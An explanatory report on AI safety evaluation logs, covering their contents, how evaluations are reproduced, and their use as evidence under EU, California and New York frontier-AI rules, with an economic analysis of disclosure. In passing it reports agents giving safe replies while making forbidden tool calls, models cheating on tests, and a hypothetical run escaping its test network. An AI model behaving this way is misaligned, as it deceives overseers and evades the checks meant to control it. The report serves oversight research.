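# AI safety evaluation logs as scientific records and as regulatory evidence

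## What is a safety evaluation log, and who wants to read it?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to do so. A tester might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or give it an office task and watch whether it opens a file it was told not to open. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. Each test can produce an evaluation log, which is the full record of the test, with its settings, inputs, outputs, scores and failed runs.

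Researchers need these logs to check a result and to repeat the test. Regulators, investigators and people suing a developer want them as evidence of what the developer knew about its model, and when. Using the logs as evidence could make them less useful to researchers. A company that expects hostile readers might skip a test, leave out a finding, or word and trim its logs so that they won't harm the company if outsiders read them (sanitised logging). But the prospect of inspection might also make companies keep better records. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the rules.

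### What the log holds

Many current tests involve agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line and work through a task in many steps. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, and a run is one attempt at one task. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and prompts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs.

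The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before any task), the task text, the tools, and the conditions under which the run stops. These come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company serving the model, so it can be hard to work out afterwards exactly what the agent saw. Execution is a loop in which the model writes something, often after reasoning, calls a tool, and reads the result or error before continuing. A run can take a handful of steps or thousands. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because graders make mistakes. For example, a scoring bug in one benchmark led testers to underestimate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

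A transcript is the step-by-step record of what a model received and produced in one run. The AI Security Institute, the British government's model-testing body, generates thousands of them, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. That is a lot to store and read, but dangerous behaviour may appear nowhere else. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) re-examined the public records of a test called GAP, which had scored whether agents refused harmful requests in their written replies. The reply was safe in 4,855 cases, but in 1,002 of those, about a fifth, the agent made a forbidden tool call.

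Crashed runs belong in the log too, though testers often discard them. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found none that reports, next to the headline score, how many runs failed, crashed or never started. Most dropped the failures without showing a count. Testers can have good reasons to exclude broken runs. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a cybersecurity test of 40 tasks with ten runs each, and they filtered out the incomplete runs before studying the rest. But outsiders need to know how many runs were removed and why.

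Dubois and colleagues read those transcripts because the model had scored lower than they expected. They found that it sometimes declined to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous". So the low score was partly due to refusals, and a user who got around them might get much more out of the model.

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools or training, to draw out the most a model can do. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that nobody can tell from a pass rate alone whether more engineering would have solved more tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final ones. It also asks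 them to tag each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. Without the tags, an outsider can mistake a development run for a final test, and a tester can disown an unwelcome result by claiming the run was only for development.

### What a second team needs

Repeating a test can mean rerunning it or rescoring the old runs. To rerun it, a second team needs the model version, the provider that served the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, and the settings for generation and scoring. The provider matters because, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, some providers swap a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without notice and keep the same model name. Answers also vary somewhat from run to run, even when the weights are identical and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness,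 is zero.

In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen published benchmarks and compared the scores with the official records, item by item. On a benchmark of factual questions, about 92% of the scores matched, and they attribute the mismatches to random sampling. On another benchmark, the same recipe had selected different test items, so the scores could not be compared. On a third, one model's official answers were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. A reader with only the averages could not have told these causes apart.

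Rescoring needs only the transcripts and the grading records, not access to the model, and it is much cheaper than rerunning the evaluation. Masters and colleagues argue that agent runs nobody preserved are in practice lost, since recreating them means rebuilding a setup that has since changed and paying for every run again.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on a benchmark that simulates airline customer service and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Some instructions contradicted the answer key, some requests were ambiguous, and some tasks had faults in the database or the grading. When they rescored the models without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. If a test of dangerous abilities had the same faults, it would make the models look about half as capable as they are.

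None of this is settled practice yet. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires model evaluations to be reproducible.

### Log formats and public collections

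Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, has one of the more complete log formats. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect writes a log even when a test fails or someone interrupts it, and that a retry creates a new file without changing the old one. The file holds the model, the task, the settings, any errors, and each test item with its input, output, target and score. One command extracts the settings so that another team can rerun the test. If a tester corrects a score with the built-in editing function, the log keeps the old score along with the editor's name and reason.

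An Inspect log has limits as a record, though. By default, Inspect saves the raw traffic with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors. Its documentation also warns that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". The warning is about malicious code in other people's files, but it applies equally to logs used as evidence. A dishonest tester could falsify the edit history along with everything else, so the history mainly protects against carelessness.

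Records made without such software are less complete. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 reporting formats and found that, on average across them, only 23% of records give the temperature. To fix this, they offer a shared format, with converters for Inspect and two other testing frameworks, and a public database that covers more than 22,000 models. Each entry records whether the developer or an outside party ran the test, and entries do not change after acceptance, so corrections stay visible. But most of the data is scores and settings, and transcripts are optional.

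Some groups do publish transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all 21,730 runs behind their leaderboard, which had cost about $40,000 to produce. They found in those logs that one of their agents had benefited from leaked data, and they discarded its results. Several prominent benchmarks for coding agents now release logs with their scores.

Transcripts of safety tests are harder to share because they can be dangerous or commercially sensitive. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, restricts access to its transcripts and reports that 52,381 of its 54,489 dialogues were usable. *APort Vault* (2026), which tests the controls on payments by AI agents, makes 225,964 records public, along with error counts. It withholds the working attack software for safety reasons, and the transcripts of one model, GLM-5.3, because the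 terms of the model's provider, Z.ai, required it. A contract can therefore keep part of a safety record private even when the testers are willing to share it.

These collections are academic and independent. Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers should by default release the logs of their own tests with each model, restricting access where necessary. They expect developers to object, citing trade secrets, privacy and contamination (future models may train on the published answers).

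### One log, three scores

In an invented example, a developer tests whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, and has promised extra safeguards if the model scores 20% or more. The model attempts each of 100 tasks five times, which makes 500 runs. 30 runs crash and 90 succeed. The model solves 34 of the 100 tasks at least once.

| Measure | Calculation | Score | Against the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
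| Successful share of all runs | 90 of 500 | 18% | Below |
| Successful share of runs that finished | 90 of 470 | 19% | Below |
| Tasks solved at least once | 34 of 100 | 34% | Above |

All of these are ordinary ways to count. Inspect supports both treatments of crashed runs. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* describes leaving them unscored, which gives 19%, and showing a warning on the screen. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an option to score them on whatever the agent had done before the crash, which gives 18% here if none of them had reached the answer. Runs that hit a time or token limit do count, nearly always as failures, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, so a tester can lower the score by setting a tighter limit.

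The score would be lower still if the developer counted only tasks that the model solves on all five attempts. The 34 solved tasks account for at least one success each, which leaves at most 56 of the 90 successes. Each task with a perfect record needs four more, so there can be at most 14 such tasks, and the score would be 14% or less.

The right figure depends on the threat. If an attacker can try five times and can tell when an attempt has worked, the 34% is the relevant figure. The 18% is more accurate if a failed attempt would alert the victim. For a danger threshold, the higher figure is probably better, but a developer could defend the lower one in good faith.

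The 18% score is also uncertain. If ten of the 30 crashed runs had succeeded instead, the score would be exactly 20%. Even if each run is treated as independent, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 21%.

Now suppose the developer reports the result in its model card (often called a system card), the document it publishes about a model and its test results. The card gives a score of 18%, below the threshold. That score is accurate, but readers would need the log to learn that the developer could have chosen another standard measure, which puts the model above the threshold.

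Selective reporting means publishing some of the tests, measures or results and leaving out others because of what they show. If the developer had planned to use the 34% measure and changed to the 18% one without saying so, that would be outcome switching. An outsider cannot tell from the results in a log which measure came first, and needs a dated plan to find out. In medicine, researchers enter a clinical trial's plan in a public database, called a trial registry, before the trial starts and add its results afterwards. AI has no established equivalent, though some testers do fix and publish their plans in advance, as *APort Vault* did.

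Real tests show gaps of the same size. Masters and colleagues rescored archived machine-learning competition entries from a benchmark called MLE-Bench, changing only the definition of a pass. The score was 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. On two simpler question-and-answer and coding tests, different scoring code moved the results by a percentage point or less. So the scoring rule matters most for long, many-step tasks, which are also the tasks that make people worry about agents. Masters and colleagues propose a standard format for publishing runs together with the scoring rule and a list of what the score leaves out. The format would not prevent selective reporting, as they concede, but it would make omissions easier to find.

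### Four readers

A researcher wants the whole log, especially the failed runs and discarded settings, often years later and for a question nobody had asked at the time. CAISI, for instance, built a tool to search its own past transcripts for cases where models had cheated on a test. A published correction can hurt the log's author, but it is the worst a researcher can do. Researchers usually cannot force a company to hand anything over, so they depend on its goodwill.

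A regulator has the narrower aim of checking whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether any result crossed a threshold, and whether the developer's public statements match its records. Depending on the law, a regulator can demand the log, fine the company or order changes. It may also receive incident reports. California's and New York's frontier AI laws, for example, require developers to report critical safety incidents. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, may leave no trace except in a log, and that trace is lost if the log is deleted. This is why retention periods, the time for which a law requires a company to keep a record, matter.

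An auditor checks a company's records against a standard and wants them to be complete. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for views on AI accountability, the accounting firm PwC listed what an audit would need, including the results of tests throughout development and the design of the company's controls. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) reports suggestions for how long to keep records, ranging from three years after a system goes out of use to at least seven. An auditor can report missing records or refuse to sign off, but normally sees only what the company agrees to show.

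Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, test internal models and review unpublished evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report.

The opposing party in a lawsuit reads the log for proof that the company knew of the danger. In the US, each side can force the other to hand over relevant documents, which can include evaluation logs, during a stage of the lawsuit called discovery. In the invented example, a lawyer for someone harmed in a cyberattack would look first at the 34% and any engineer's comment beside it. That lawyer has no duty to explain why 18% was also a reasonable figure, and may well quote a debugging run if it looks bad enough. The log's author can end up paying damages or a settlement, or facing a humiliating headline.

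The main protection against disclosure is privilege, a legal rule that lets a party withhold certain documents, such as confidential communications with its lawyers made for legal advice. A log that engineers keep for ordinary engineering reasons does not normally become privileged just because a lawyer later receives a copy, so a company has some reason to involve its lawyers before the test begins.

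## Which laws turn evaluation records into compliance evidence?

Lawyers can keep some test records out of court, but several new laws require developers to record their safety tests or to publish statements that only those records can prove or disprove. The main ones, which apply to companies that build the most powerful models, are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under each, an evaluation log can become evidence of whether a company followed the law or the safety policy the law required it to write.

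None of the three requires a developer to keep the full log. New York came closest with a 2025 law that required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, but it repealed that requirement in March 2026.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the details. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety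 & Security Chapter*.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act. It can also fine a company for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so poor records are a legal risk even if the model is safe.

The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, which it defines as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and test conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can check the results or improve on them. A company can show this through peer review, by having an independent team successfully repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) its test data, code, environment and elicitation methods. It can also point to its use of public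 tools and technical standards. This last option is much weaker, because a company can run a test with standard software and still keep too little of the log for anyone to repeat it.

The requirement covers only the full risk assessment that a company must complete before releasing a model and again when circumstances change. Between these assessments, companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations (the Code's term), such as automated tests at set points during training, which are exempt from the standards of rigour. The exemption saves a lot of effort, but the lighter tests may be the first to show that a dangerous ability is emerging.

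In the full assessment, testers must try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would to draw out the model's abilities. They must also have the budget to check the results for software bugs and refusals that make the model seem weaker than it is. Dubois and colleagues found such refusals by reading transcripts, and a company probably couldn't do this check without transcripts. The Code therefore gives companies a good reason to create detailed logs.

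The companies must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must also explain the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compare the scores across model versions and test settings. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

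The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent test, a sample can be a whole transcript. The company must also include any other run that materially informs the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office later asks for more random samples, the company must supply "a sufficiently large number".

These rules would help with the invented cyberattack test, in which the same 500 runs gave scores of 18%, 19% and 34%. The developer would have to explain how it scored the test, which would at least alert the AI Office that other measures were possible. If the developer had also calculated the 34%, the duty to report all relevant results would seem to cover it. But the developer initially decides which results are relevant, and the AI Office would start with as few as five of the 500 runs.

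The company must keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including their results and strategies, for at least ten years after a model's release, and provide it on request. The Code sets no period for keeping transcripts. The AI Office has the right to ask for more samples, but a company that has deleted its transcripts has none to send, so a cautious company would probably keep them.

Companies must also keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, "for the purpose of evidencing adherence to this Chapter". They don't have to collect this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A company can therefore assemble part of its evidence after it knows what the regulator is looking for, and such evidence deserves less trust than notes made at the time of the test.

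The Code also normally requires an independent external evaluation, and it bars the company from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of those tests without the evaluators' permission. This protects the tests from interference and keeps their content out of future training. However, the evaluator may then hold the only copy of the log, and the ten-year rule binds only the company.

The Code also makes outcome switching harder. Each company must write a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, finalise it at least two weeks before releasing a model, and record the date, content and reason of every later change. A company that had set a threshold of 20% in its framework would have to record and explain a change to 40%. But the framework doesn't have to specify whether the 20% refers to runs or to tasks, so the company could still switch from one to the other without changing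 the threshold.

Outside researchers get much less than the AI Office, which must keep what it receives confidential. Companies publish a summary of the Model Report only if and to the extent that this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. The EU's fairly demanding requirements therefore produce a record for the regulator alone.

### California's SB 53

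California requires less, but more of what it requires is public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers report basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks.

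The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Tests of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would normally fall outside this definition, although they may matter a great deal in lawsuits.

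The law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. It doesn't require the number of runs, the settings, the scoring rule or any transcripts. In the invented example, a sentence stating that the score was 18%, below the threshold, might well be enough.

A developer can publish all this in its model card, which then serves as the legally required report. Model cards began as voluntary documents, and the main risk of a careless statement in one was embarrassment. SB 53 now prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. These prohibitions do not apply to statements that were both reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith.

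Suppose California's Attorney General sued over the 18%. The state would argue that the card misled readers because the model could solve 34% of the tasks within five attempts. The developer would answer that it had used a standard measure in good faith. Both would need the log and the accompanying notes. A plan dated before the first run that specified the measure behind the 18% would strongly support the developer's case, while a draft card that gave the 34% would seriously weaken it. The good-faith exception therefore gives honest developers a reason to keep records, particularly of why they made a choice, but it gives a developer that switched measures a reason not to keep them.

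The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only large developers are liable. Smaller developers are under the same ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for them.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the only retention period in SB 53. It covers only what a developer redacts from a published document, so it doesn't apply to a failed run that the developer never included in the report.

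This gives developers an incentive to omit awkward results rather than redact them. A developer that redacts a result leaves a visible gap, and must justify the redaction in writing and keep a copy of the original for five years. None of this applies if it leaves the result out of the summary, although the omission could make the summary misleading. Failure to keep redacted material is also missing from the list of violations that carry a fine. The Attorney General might argue that the published document was not "compliant" without the stored original, but that is less direct than a fine for deleting it.

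Evaluation records can also help show that a developer broke its own promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside testers and its reviews before release. It must then follow the framework or face the same $1 million fine. If a developer promises in its framework to run a cyberattack test before each release, the lack of any log would be strong evidence of a violation, though a vaguer promise would be harder to break.

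SB 53 gives state officials no routine right to inspect the logs behind a summary. Large developers regularly report the risks from using their models internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, but only in summary form, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. An employee may be a more practical source. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53. An engineer who had seen the 34% and thought the card was misleading could report that without waiting for a lawsuit.

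### New York's deleted replication clause

The version of New York's RAISE Act that both houses passed in June 2025 would have applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text under *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Companies would have had to record the specific tests and results used in their safety assessments, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

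The clause had limits. Developers only had to record this information "as and when reasonably possible", which would have excused some gaps. It covered tests "used in" an assessment, so a developer could have argued that an abandoned test or a debugging run didn't count. The clause mentioned third parties to define how much detail the records needed, but gave them no right to see anything. The state could demand the developer's safety protocol, which described its safeguards and testing procedure, but the bill gave it no similar right to the test records.

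It also asked only for enough detail to repeat the procedure, not for the full log. A developer could perhaps have complied and still deleted the transcripts. Another team could then have rerun the test but not rescored the original runs.

New York's duty would still have been stronger than anything in SB 53, and in one way stronger than the EU's. The Code requires reproducible tests, but its retention period applies to descriptions of those tests. New York would have required the stored record itself to be detailed enough for someone to repeat the test.

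The 2025 text also barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the same section, which probably included the test records. If so, a developer that falsified a log to hide a result would have violated the law by that act alone. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and they applied to bad record-keeping as well as to dangerous releases.

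The bill also banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, through certain weapons or crimes. Its record-keeping rules were the strictest, and the detailed test records they required would have been the obvious evidence for the Attorney General to use against a developer who broke this ban.

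In December 2025, the journalist Issie Lapowsky reported in the AI news publication Transformer, citing two sources, that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the bill's entire text with a minimally changed version of California's. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, after the legislature had agreed to amend it. The New York Legislature's later bill, *S. 8828* (2026), was in print by January 8. Hochul signed it on March 27, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

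The 2025 text specified that it would take effect 90 days after the governor signed it, so the replication clause was probably law for about a week in March before the amendment replaced it and moved the start date to January 1, 2027.

The amendment replaced the whole article that contained the clause. Large developers now have to summarise their risk assessments and results, as in California, and can do so in a model card. The redaction rules also match California's, including the requirement to keep the unredacted information for five years. The two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an alert from another law firm, calls them identical, but only New York's law says the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. The words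 "in detail" do not apply to the summaries of tests.

Under the new rule on false statements, the Attorney General no longer has to prove that the developer knew a statement was false, but the developer can use California's defence that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The new rule also omits the word "omissions". It covers statements about risk and compliance, whereas the old rule covered the documents themselves, so a doctored log now matters mainly if it leads to a misleading statement. Fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

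The amendment's closing sections do not restore the replication clause. In the Assembly's version, the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, these sections cover lost share value, other legal duties, the law's scope, exemptions for universities, and penalties. The amendment also adds a disclosure statement, but it covers a company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its tests.

The law's last section lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the law, and consider further "reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power to make developers report their testing procedures in enough detail for others to repeat them. Whether it could also make them store unpublished logs is less clear, since the section mentions reporting and publication but not retention. DWT points out that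 California's law gives its agency no comparable general power to make rules.

The public explanations for the rewrite are all general. In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That complaint could apply to the replication clause, which did not define what counted as sufficient detail, but Hochul did not single it out. She also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI With Transparency & Reporting Rules*. Tech:NYC (2025), the local industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step away from "patchwork policy".

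Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had pressed for a text closer to SB 53. But Lapowsky's sources said the governor's proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC had sought, and that the group had preferred some of the original wording. Lapowsky and Axios both listed what the rewrite would remove, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases, but neither listed the replication clause. Berman and Oberfield describe hard bargaining over the size of the fines and the deadline for incident reports, which the legislature kept at 72 hours.

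The clause most likely disappeared because the governor replaced the whole text that contained it. None of these accounts contains an argument that replicable records would be too expensive, reveal secrets or discourage testing, so the deletion is weak evidence that developers feared this duty. New York did lose the chance to find out how they would have responded to it.

### Audits and automatic logs

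Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires audits. An auditor can compare a developer's published summary with the records behind it, a check that California and New York leave mostly to investigations and whistleblowers. The value of the audit will depend on which records the developer has kept and which of them the auditor may see. An auditor who sees only a summary and a description would not detect a missing run.

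The EU's AI Act also has a logging rule, but it is less relevant to evaluation logs than it sounds. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs they control for at least six months. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most such systems, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

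These logs mainly record how a system behaves in use, which can help trace the cause of an accident. They don't show which safety tests a company ran before release or how many attempts it discarded. Six months is also a short retention period for researchers.

The table compares the rules that deal with safety tests directly. New York has two rows because the 2025 text and its replacement differ so much.

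| Rules | Raw logs | Reports and summaries | Retention | Who may see them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation, more on request | Full Model Report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Descriptions of evaluations: at least 10 years after release | AI Office sees the report and samples; public sees any summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
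| California SB 53 | No requirement | Large developers publish summaries of risk assessments and results | Redacted information: 5 years | Public sees the summaries; no routine official access to logs | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text (repealed) | Test details and results sufficient to repeat the procedure; transcripts not mentioned | Published safety protocol, with redactions | Test records: deployment plus 5 years | State could demand the protocol; no stated right to the test records | $10 million, then $30 million |
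| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | No requirement | As in California | Redacted information: 5 years | Public sees the summaries; no routine official access to logs | $1 million, then $3 million |

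## Why might people record less once records can be used against them?

These laws leave developers a lot of choice about what to record. A developer worried about fines or lawsuits can protect itself by skipping a test, running it without writing anything down, keeping a sanitised log, or keeping an honest log and reporting the results selectively.

### Which responses leave a trace

A developer that skips a test leaves almost no evidence, because there is no log to demand. If a model card doesn't report a test, outsiders can't tell whether the developer skipped it or hid the result. They can prove the developer at fault only if it had promised to run the test or a law required it. Skipping tests is also the worst response for research, because nobody can recover data that were never collected.

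A test run without a log still leaves traces. Computing bills show that something ran, and engineers remember what they saw and may later testify or go to a regulator. But these traces mostly show that a test took place and reveal little about its result. Large automated tests are also awkward to run without a log. Inspect, for example, writes one automatically, so someone would have to delete the file. It is much easier to avoid a record when an engineer probes a model by hand and tells a colleague about it in conversation.

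An outsider can easily find a sanitised log but will struggle to tell that it has been sanitised. Suppose an engineer writes "run 212 excluded, configuration issue" where an earlier draft had "run 212 got out of the test network". Both statements might be true. To notice the change, an outsider would need to compare the log with another record, such as the raw transcript, the earlier draft or messages between colleagues. If the engineer has trimmed the transcript too, there may be nothing left to compare the log with.

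Selective reporting leaves the clearest evidence, because the full log still exists and anyone who obtains it can compare it with the model card. It therefore gives a developer little protection in court, where a discrepancy between the two documents can look like concealment, though it may still help with customers and the press. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate the AI industry and assume that a company's published score on a benchmark is always its best so far. If random error moves a score by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of five repeat tests will on average be 2.3 points too high. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest score instead, which would on average be too low by the same amount.

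People also record less for reasons unrelated to the law. Tests cost money, transcripts take up storage, and model cards have to be short enough to read. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that fear of the law caused the gap.

### Why silence can fail

Economists developed most of the relevant theory for sellers and buyers. With AI models, the buyer can be anyone whose opinion of a model's safety matters to its developer, such as customers, regulators or the public.

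Grossman (1981) argues in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that hiding bad news doesn't work. He imagines a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can be vague about the number but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to a guarantee. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even if it is low and even if there is no competitor.

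Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman reports everything. Milgrom states that this holds only if the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something.

Suppose everyone knows that ten AI developers have run the same cyberattack test. The developer with the safest result publishes it to stand out. The next safest then publishes too, because otherwise outsiders would group it with the eight whose results are worse. This continues until only the most dangerous model has no published result, so outsiders can infer that its result was the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably, no law would be needed to make developers publish their results.

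However, it depends on several assumptions, which Dranove and Jin (2010) list in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of this literature. Among other things, quality must have a single, well-defined dimension, sellers must know their own quality, disclosure must be free, and buyers must draw rational conclusions from silence. AI safety tests fit these assumptions poorly. The invented cyberattack test gave three defensible scores from one log, and few customers would notice which of them was missing from a model card. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. Leading AI developers might be similarly reluctant to disclose results from a test that every current model fails.

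### When nobody knows who tested

The most important gap in the argument is that outsiders often don't know whether a test took place. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers who may or may not have learned something about their firm's value. If investors can't tell which managers are informed, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

To illustrate, suppose each model has a risk score between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and each developer wants its model to look as safe as possible. A quarter of developers have never run the test. Outsiders can't tell which ones, so they assign every silent developer the average risk of the silent group.

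The average risk among silent developers is about 67. Developers who tested and found a risk below 67 publish, because that makes them look safer, and the rest stay silent. Half of the silent group never tested and has an average risk of 50, while the other half is hiding a bad result and has an average risk of 83. Outsiders are right to be suspicious of silence, but they are not suspicious enough to make developers publish the worst results, so a third of those who tested hide what they found.

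If only 1% of developers had skipped the test, the cutoff would rise to about 91, and only the worst 9% or so of results would stay hidden. Publishing the fact that a test has begun, even without the result, would therefore help a lot. A developer could no longer claim ignorance, and withholding the result would count against it. Medical trial registries provide this kind of information.

An honest developer that hasn't tested can't easily prove it, so it may be taken for one with something to hide. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that no private auditor can certify that a company hasn't tested, because an auditor can't find out everything the company knows. They assume that the state can sometimes establish this, since it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

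### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Requiring developers to publish whatever they find can discourage them from testing, because a developer that finds nothing has nothing to publish. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, working paper 1984, journal version 1985) is the standard source for this objection. The clearest case is a free test. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller has no reason to avoid the test, because it can hide a bad result. Buyers know this, so they assume that any silent seller has tested and is hiding something, which pushes sellers to disclose, as in Grossman's argument. When disclosure is compulsory, buyers can believe a seller who says nothing, because silence now means that the seller hasn't tested. A seller who would lose more from a bad result than it would gain from a good one can then choose not to test.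 In this case, buyers have less information than they would without the disclosure law.

Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

Polinsky and Shavell extended the analysis to tests that cost money, with costs that differ between companies. Compulsory disclosure reduces the value of testing in two ways. A company that tests can no longer hide a bad result. And a company that doesn't test looks better than before, because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding anything. In the example with risk scores, a developer under voluntary disclosure improves its apparent risk by an average of 22 points if it tests. Under compulsory disclosure it gains nothing on average, because it looks like a 50 if it doesn't test and, on average, like a 50 if it does. (The companies in Polinsky and Shavell's model still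 gain something, since they can adjust their prices once they know the risk.)

In their model, either rule can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure reveals companies' bad news, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more good news. The argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI risks, because the bad results matter most for safety, and those are the ones companies hide. But the model leaves out an important benefit of testing, which is that an AI developer can repair a flaw it finds in private.

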